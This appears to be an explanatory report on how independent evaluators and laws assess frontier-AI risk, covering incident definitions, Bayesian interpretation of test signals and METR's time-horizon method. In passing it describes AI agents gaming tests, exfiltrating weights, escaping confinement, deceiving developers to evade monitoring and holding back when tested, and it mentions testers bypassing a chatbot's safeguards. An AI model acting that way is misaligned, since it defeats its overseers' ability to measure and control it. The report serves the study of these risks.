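# Independent Risk Reports on Frontier AI: What They Can Establish and How They Should Be Updated

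## Who writes independent risk reports, and how a report reaches a conclusion

An independent risk report on frontier AI is a published document in which an organisation outside the AI companies argues from evidence to a conclusion about the danger posed by an AI system or by a company's use of it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. Developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its claims about risk. The reports mostly concern severe dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) acting outside human control.

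Developers also write about these dangers themselves. A developer that releases a model usually publishes a system card with it, which describes the model, the company's own tests and the precautions it took. Some developers also publish full risk reports. Anthropic has published reports on sabotage, the danger that its models might covertly undermine the work they are doing, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, published reviews of two of them in October 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders sometimes contribute to a developer's own assessment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI took METR's advice on a risk assessment of its model gpt-oss-120b, and METR then published a summary of that advice. A reader can judge how independent a finding is by asking who ran the test and who drew the conclusion, since these can be different organisations.

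### Why outsiders

A developer that judges its own model has a financial interest in the result. If it finds a serious danger, it may have to delay a product or spend more on precautions while its competitors do neither. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Security Institute as prime minister, gave the usual argument in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year, argues more modestly that outsiders can check a company's claims without its conflict of interest and may find weaknesses that the company's staff missed. But independence doesn't solve the technical difficulties of testing, and the institute thought the science too immature for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

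Another reason is that much of the evidence about a frontier model never leaves the company, so the public cannot check a system card against the records behind it. An evaluator with access can check some of those records but must keep secrets too. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. Access also has limits. The Star reported that the British institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their top models, and that the institute shares much of its own work only with certain companies and government agencies.

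Testing a model at release can also come too late, because developers first use new models internally to write code and run experiments. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, argued in September 2026 that testing the finished model could not have caught a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants evaluators to work inside developers and has begun to place its own staff there. But the reasoning is sound, because testing a final version cannot prevent what an earlier version has already done.

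### The evaluators and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It is now a separate private nonprofit funded mostly by donations. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the developers' models, which it needs for its tests and which a developer could withdraw. When METR and the British institute reach the same finding, the agreement is between two organisations with a financial tie, because the institute is a donor to METR.

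The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model or withhold one from release. Many of its people come from the companies it tests, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

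Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to The Star, it was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

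The centre has a wider remit than evaluators usually do. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is assigned to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second duty is in tension with the first. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though NIST lists work under the newest name, including an item on a Chinese model released that August.

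Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It grew with philanthropic funding, including $2,178,700 from the foundation Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research General Support*). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). AI developers are obvious potential buyers, so Apollo's plan depends on managing the commercial pressure that METR avoids through its rule against company money.

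Other private organisations supply evidence for risk reports. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, worked with METR to build a test of long programming projects. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its *Funders* page. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that works with developers and governments, reported more than $30 million in recent funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The private side of the field is small, and Coefficient Giving has paid for a noticeable share of it.

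### From single models to whole companies

METR's list of model evaluations begins on 17 March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, which the team, then called ARC Evals, had tested before their release. Britain announced its AI safety institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American institutes went on to test models together before release. By September 2026 METR's list had grown to fifteen reports, each about one model or a few. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Outside evaluation of closed models has therefore mostly been done with the developer's help.

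In late 2025 METR announced that it would switch to assessing each company "as an entity" at regular intervals. It carried out the first assessment in February and March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a second between August and October. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment risks than testing one model at its public launch. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or aims conflict with what its developer and users intend. A minor example is an agent that secretly alters a test so that its unfinished program appears to work. A company may run several models internally, with different permissions and monitoring, and a report on only the model it is selling will miss most of that.

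### The chain of inference

Whatever its scope, a risk report has to get from something an evaluator saw to a judgement about danger. The argument runs through five links:

1. **Observation.** What happened in a test, in a company's records or in the world.
2. **Claim about capability or propensity.** What the model can do, or what it tends to do.
3. **Claim about safeguards.** Whether existing precautions would stop it or limit the damage.
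4. **Threat scenario.** Who or what would cause harm, by what steps, and to whom.
5. **Conclusion about risk.** How likely the harm is and how bad it would be, for particular models over a particular period.

Capability means what a model can do when it tries and is well prompted and equipped. In spring 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A success like that is good evidence of capability, at least under the conditions of the test. Failure is much weaker evidence of a lack of capability, because the evaluator may not have drawn out what the model can do. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. Evaluators do this by rewording instructions, training the model further on the subject, giving it software for searching the web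 and managing files, or increasing its computing budget. In its first year the institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much as a motivated attacker could. It also warned that evaluators will overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so it keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. A model may be able to write malicious code but almost always decline to. How much propensity matters depends on the risk. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal supplies the intent, so what matters is what the model can do and how easily someone can make it comply. If the risk is that agents will act against their developer's wishes, an evaluator needs evidence about what they do unprompted, which a high score on a programming test does not provide.

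A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour by a model or its users, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or using software to watch an agent's actions. The Star reported in May 2026 that the British institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. This shows that a skilled team could defeat those safeguards at that time. It is poor evidence of what an amateur could do in an hour, and it does not cover any fixes OpenAI made afterwards.

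A threat scenario connects these findings to harm. The AI Security Institute calls building such scenarios "risk modelling" and says that without it "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks." Much of a scenario depends on facts outside the model, such as how well the target defends itself, what an attacker could already do with a search engine, and which practical steps no chatbot can perform.

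A good measurement can still fall well short of a conclusion about risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the American centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Models generally answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway. The accuracy scores are evidence about capability, and the willingness to answer is evidence about propensity, but neither shows whether a novice with those answers could make anything in a laboratory. Scale's head of policy left the analysis to the government.

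In its first company-wide assessment, METR explicitly considered, in turn, what agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether safeguards would stop them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) described METR's conclusion in terms of means, motive and opportunity.

An invented example shows how a report can move from a supported finding to unsupported conclusions. An evaluator gives a model 50 exercises, each of which requires it to break into a small practice network that no one is watching for intruders, and the model succeeds in 40. The evaluator reports that the model can break into small, unwatched networks without human help, which the evidence supports. The evaluator then claims that the developer's safeguards would not stop criminals from using the model in the same way. But the developer had switched those safeguards off for the test, so the evaluator never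 learned how well they work. The evaluator goes on to call the risk to hospitals severe. It may well be, but the exercises give no reason to think so, because they tested neither the safeguards nor a network defended as a hospital's would be.

If the developer replies that its safeguards make the model safe but offers no test of them, that conclusion has no more support than the evaluator's alarm. The 40 successes are still a valid finding, and a careful reader would accept them while rejecting both conclusions.

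Even a complete argument holds only for its assessment window, which is the dates and models its conclusions cover. METR's first company-wide exercise covered February and March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May, seven weeks after the window closed. The report's conclusions did not apply to any model that a developer had started using in those seven weeks.

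## Early warning signals and incidents: what each one proves

An early warning signal is evidence, such as a high score on a hacking test, that a harmful event has become possible or more likely, before anyone knows of such an event. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unauthorised action. Incidents attract more attention and are the best evidence that something can happen, but a well-designed test is often better evidence of how likely it is.

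### Between a warning and a harm

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew up definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, after a comparison of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They start from the difference between actual and potential harm. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

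- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The definition of harm is broad enough to count financial losses as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health. A model can also cause an incident before its release, for example if its training infringes copyright.

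The OECD's scheme is awkward for an important kind of frontier AI event. If an agent breaks out of the computer system meant to confine it but does no damage, the breakout is only a hazard under the OECD's definition. But anyone studying whether developers can control their agents is worried about the breakout itself, so it makes sense to call it an incident whether or not anyone was harmed.

A hazard also differs from a signal, which is someone's evidence that the hazard exists. If a fault in a company's monitoring software leaves a third of its agents' actions unrecorded, the fault is a hazard from the day it appears, even if nobody notices for a year. The signal comes when an audit finds the fault. A signal can be false, as when a badly designed test makes a harmless model look dangerous.

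A near miss is a type of hazard. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a European Union code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), defines it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose an agent tries to send its developer's model weights to an outside server and a network filter blocks the transfer. This is evidence that the model has a propensity to make such attempts and that the filter can stop them. The strength of the evidence about the filter depends on why it worked. If it blocks all such transfers, the developer has some reason for confidence, but if an engineer had switched it on that morning for another purpose, the developer was lucky.

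Now suppose researchers put the same agent in an isolated copy of the network, with fake weights, and it sends those. This is misbehaviour contained in a test, where the agent really did misbehave but nobody was at risk. Whether it would do the same in ordinary work depends on how closely the test resembled that work and on whether the agent recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness).

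### What the law counts as an incident

Legal definitions are narrower than the OECD's. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
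- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

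Every category except deception requires harm, so the theft of a frontier model's weights would not qualify if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with the model. The exception for tests covers only those designed to bring out the deception. A model that deceived its developer during an ordinary programming test could still fall within the law if the deception showed the higher catastrophic risk.

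The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same four categories. An earlier Senate text was closer to a system for collecting warning signals. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The replacement, which the governor signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's, but the deadlines still differ. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days.

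The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* presents this definition alongside the OECD's. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) pointed out that the Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one.

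Europe has two sets of deadlines. The first, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is for. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed other central duties for many of these systems to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. That leaves some doubt about when the first reports will come. The second set, in the Code of Practice, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

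| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
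| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a signatory's general-purpose model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

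The deadlines run from when the company learns of the event or of its model's part in it. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the deadline also starts to run once the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief", so a company cannot gain time by putting off a formal decision. But under all four rules, no deadline starts for an incident that nobody notices.

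The same event can count as an incident under one rule and not another. For example, an AI agent working inside a developer might break into another company's server and copy files, injuring nobody but leaving that company with $2 million in repairs. This is an incident under the OECD's definition because the company lost money. In California and New York, it probably isn't a critical safety incident unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A developer that had signed the European code might have five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. Readers can therefore learn little from a count of "AI incidents" unless they know which definition it uses.

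These rules collect little evidence of danger before harm occurs. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73, but companies have to report only after a serious incident, so a report can warn only about later incidents. The Code of Practice asks for data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats when a danger becomes reportable as one of seven basic choices in designing such a system. Legislators have mostly chosen a late point. California and New York do collect some earlier evidence by requiring large developers to regularly send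 the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Those summaries are confidential, so for warnings before harm the public relies mainly on independent evaluators and on what developers choose to disclose.

### How much a signal should change a judgement

A signal changes the probability of something, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous capability. A test flags 80% of the models that have it and, by mistake, 20% of those that don't. In a group of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. So the probability that a flagged model has the capability is

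80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

Of the 740 models that pass the test, 20 have the capability, so a pass lowers the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 3%. Although the test is reasonably good, more than two thirds of its alarms are false because models without the capability are much more common.

Now suppose that some models hold back when they recognise they are being tested, so the test catches only 40% of those with the capability. It then passes 60 dangerous models along with the same 720 harmless ones. The probability that a model is dangerous after a pass is 60/780, or about 8%, so the developer learns very little from a pass. A flag is also less informative than before, because it raises the probability only to about 18%.

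A flag's strength as evidence depends on how much more often the test flags dangerous models than harmless ones. In the original example, it flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a ratio of four, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. When models hold back, the ratio falls to two. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, the ratio would be one and the result would provide no information.

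The starting figure of 10% matters just as much, and nobody knows what it should be for frontier models. Reasoning correctly from the same flag in the original test, a reader who started at 1% would reach only about 4%, while one who started at 50% would reach 80%. Evaluators can avoid choosing a starting figure by reporting how often the test detects the capability and how often it raises a false alarm, so that readers can apply their own.

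Several tests can provide much stronger evidence than one, but only if their errors are independent. In the original example, two independent flags would raise the probability from 10% to 64%, and two independent passes would lower it to below 1%. If the model held back on both tests for the same reason, the second pass would add almost nothing.

### What clean results can rule out

Evaluators often run a model many times without seeing the behaviour they are looking for. If the behaviour has probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

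If a behaviour does not appear in 300 test runs, it could still occur in 1% of runs. At any higher rate, the evaluator would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it. At a 1% rate, an agent that carried out 100,000 tasks a day would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, an evaluator would need about three million runs in which the behaviour never appeared.

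Even this bound is too low if the runs are not independent. An evaluator might get 300 runs by setting 30 tasks ten times each. If the model behaves much the same way each time it gets a given task, the evaluator has closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. Imperfect detection also raises the bound. If the evaluator's checks would catch only 40% of bad behaviour, 300 independent runs that appear clean are compatible with a rate as high as about 2.5%.

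The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the use the report covers. It can't show how a model would behave with better tools or new permissions, because those could change *p*.

### What an incident settles, and what silence doesn't

A single incident disproves a claim that something cannot happen. If a developer argues that its agents have no way to reach the internet, one agent reaching it shows the claim is false, no matter how many earlier runs had no such incident. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face is evidence of this kind.

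But an incident reveals little about frequency unless the total number of runs is also known, and usually only the developer knows it. One unauthorised break-in in a thousand agent runs would be more alarming than one in a billion.

An incident alone also doesn't show why it happened. An agent might break into a server because it misunderstood its instructions, because a user told it to, or because it was pursuing an aim of its own. Each cause would call for a different remedy. The Code of Practice requires a signatory's initial report to describe the chain of events and the harm, but allows the root cause analysis to follow later.

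Predicting the next incident is harder still, because the developer may fix the fault or a new model may behave differently. Known incidents are also a biased sample, since they include only those that someone detected. If a company's monitoring catches clumsy agents and misses careful ones, its records will make misbehaving agents look clumsier than they are.

For the same reason, the absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers notice half of all incidents and a fifth of those meet the legal definition. Only one incident in ten would then reach a regulator. If three incidents had happened, there would still be a 73% chance that the regulator had heard of none, so a lack of reports would hardly distinguish three incidents from zero.

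The public knows less about incidents than regulators do. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first anonymised, aggregated summary. New York's first summary is due a year later. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead gathers cases from public sources, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website. It is useful for finding examples, but it will miss incidents that companies keep private, and its totals may rise simply because journalists take more interest in AI.

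An absence of reported incidents is more informative when someone has a duty to look for them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that signatories to the European code must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. If a developer did this thoroughly for a year and found nothing, that would be some evidence that no serious incidents had occurred, but a year without reports is almost no evidence if nobody searched.

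### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments and developers have to make decisions before this evidence is available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

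How much evidence is enough to delay a model depends on the cost of delaying a safe model and the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Suppose a delay would cost $50 million, and releasing a model with the dangerous capability would cause $1 billion of damage. If the delay would certainly prevent the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 50/1,000, or 5%. In the earlier example, that probability is 31% for a flagged model, well above the threshold, and 3% for a model that passed, which is below it. But if models hold back in tests, the probability for a model that passed is 8%, and the developer should delay that model too.

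Of the 260 flagged models in that example, 180 would be false alarms. Delaying all 260 would be justified, even though most of the delays would turn out to be unnecessary. This is uncomfortable for an evaluator, because each false alarm is visible afterwards and makes the next warning easier to ignore. Each unnecessary delay also makes people wait for a model that would have benefited them. But a missed danger can be worse if nobody can reverse it, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them.

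The figures also depend on the precaution working. If the delay would prevent the damage only half the time, the threshold for delaying rises from 5% to 10%, and delaying the model at 8% is no longer justified. Weak evidence can justify a precaution only if the precaution is likely to work, which supports the report's concern about ineffective measures.

The dilemma is less severe when a developer has options between ignoring a warning and stopping a release, such as running a better test, watching an agent more closely or restricting it to fewer users. These steps take fairly little effort and are easy to undo, so a fairly weak signal can justify them.

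Some critics object that warnings about AI can never be proved wrong, because a model that fails a safety test is called dangerous and one that passes is accused of hiding something. The objection is sound against anyone who argues this way. A warning that would follow from any result has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the probability of danger. If a flag raises that probability, a pass must lower it. In the example, the probabilities after a flag (31%) and after a pass (3%), weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the original 10%.

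Suspecting that models hold back on tests does not make a view immune to evidence, provided the suspicion only weakens the reassurance from a pass. In the example, a pass still lowered the probability from 10% to 8%. Evaluators can also test the suspicion, for instance by training a model further on the task and checking whether its score rises by more than practice would explain. The same objection applies to a developer that takes a year without incidents as proof of safety and then treats each incident as an isolated fault, because no evidence could change its view.

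The practical answer is to decide before a test which results would raise concern and which would lower it. Developers try to do the first with early warning thresholds, which are levels of capability or speed of progress, fixed in advance, at which a developer has said it will reassess or strengthen its precautions. People can still disagree about whether a threshold has been met, as they did over one of Anthropic's, but setting it in advance makes a result harder to reinterpret afterwards. Forecasts need to be similarly specific. No outcome could disprove the claim that "AI agents may cause serious damage", but a stated probability of a defined kind of damage by a given date can be checked, at least over a series of such forecasts.

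### How to label a finding

A report should label each finding by what actually happened, and keep the label separate from how worried the evaluator is.

| Finding | Label | What it supports without further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a practice network in 40 of 50 attempts | Signal (capability) | The model can do this under the test's conditions |
| A model copies fake weights in a simulated company | Signal (contained misbehaviour) | The model did this in that simulation |
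| A fault leaves some agents' actions unrecorded | Hazard | A safeguard has a gap, which may or may not have mattered |
| A filter stops an agent from sending out real weights | Near miss | An agent tried this in real use, and the safeguard stopped it that time |
| An agent enters another firm's server without permission | Incident | This can happen under the conditions in which it did |

The label should come with the details that determine how much the finding proves. For a signal, these are the number of runs, the evaluator's chance of detecting the behaviour, and the false alarm rate, if anyone has measured it. For an incident or near miss, they are the date it happened, the date it was discovered, and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed it. The report should list the cause separately and say if it is unknown or only suspected.

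Some findings should be labelled as both incidents and early warning signals. The break-in at the other firm is an incident, and it is also a signal that a more damaging break-in is possible. The report should state these two claims separately, because the evidence that the break-in happened may be conclusive, while the chance of a worse one remains a judgement about probability.

A complete label can fit in a few lines, as in this invented example: "Signal (contained misbehaviour). In March 2026, one model copied fake weights in 6 of 200 runs of a simulation designed to elicit this behaviour. In 4 of those 6 runs, its output mentioned that the model might be in a test. No real system was affected. The cause is unknown." A journalist would have to leave out most of this entry to report that an AI had escaped from its developer.

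## Capability tests: what a score can establish

The best-known capability measurement for frontier AI is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of time horizons with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development.

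A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, though people often misread it to mean that a model can run unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can solve several times faster than a human would.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. For 29%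 of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs models on its test tasks. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. They try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

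METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

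Suppose that β is about 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have these results:

| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

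These rates are averages over many tasks, and a model's chances on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, where retrying would not help.

The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks. METR fits only two numbers for each model, so one curve has to describe both easy and hard tasks. If a new model solves a few more very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, points this out in a note for METR (2026).

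### Why the intervals are so wide

Kwa's note gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from the original collection, fitting the curve again and recording the horizon. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Kwa wrote that he could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

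The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. When METR measured Opus 4.5, only 14 tasks in its collection took a human eight hours or more. In a simplified calculation, a model that solves 7 of 14 independent tasks of about the same length could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Using the curve in the table, this range means the horizon could be about 2.7 times longer or shorter than the estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of these long tasks to 31, which lowers the factor to about two in the same calculation. The real uncertainty is larger, because a model that solves one task is more likely to solve similar ones.

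The usual interval also leaves out error in the human times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. METR ignores human attempts that fail, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa says they are left out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but he agrees that including them would lengthen the measured times.

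The rate of progress is more certain than any single measurement. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. Comparisons between models are also somewhat more reliable than individual measurements, since all the models face the same tasks. But a score 10% above the previous best is weak evidence that a new model is more capable.

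Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Their curve was better than METR's at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They did not dispute the exponential growth.

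### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation for METR of public models on skills that could speed up AI research. It concludes that these capabilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The updated evaluation still uses human working time as its comparison, but adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

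Measurements of time horizons this long depend heavily on estimates of how long the tasks take people. To time four people on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of expert work, even if nobody failed. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks were twice the true human times, a measured horizon of 40 hours would actually be about 20. Kwa had already relayed a similar concern about the older collection of tasks, where most of the longer ones had no human timings.

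In addition to measuring time horizons, METR now tests models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

METR's staff reportedly considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful, yet newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff, which makes the result hard to interpret. The models have improved at this work, but a week-long time horizon does not show that they can do a week of a researcher's work.

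Trends are harder to establish for tasks that require judgement. A program can score thousands of programming attempts overnight, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and another expert may disagree about its quality. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects this to remain difficult. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

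### What successes and failures prove

A success without cheating shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails with one elicitation method might succeed with a better scaffold or a larger computing budget. Because too small a budget can cause a failure, METR checks whether the model reached its output limit.

A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks, provided that its successes are genuine. Even if a model fails a task in all six runs, its true success rate could be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for clean runs.

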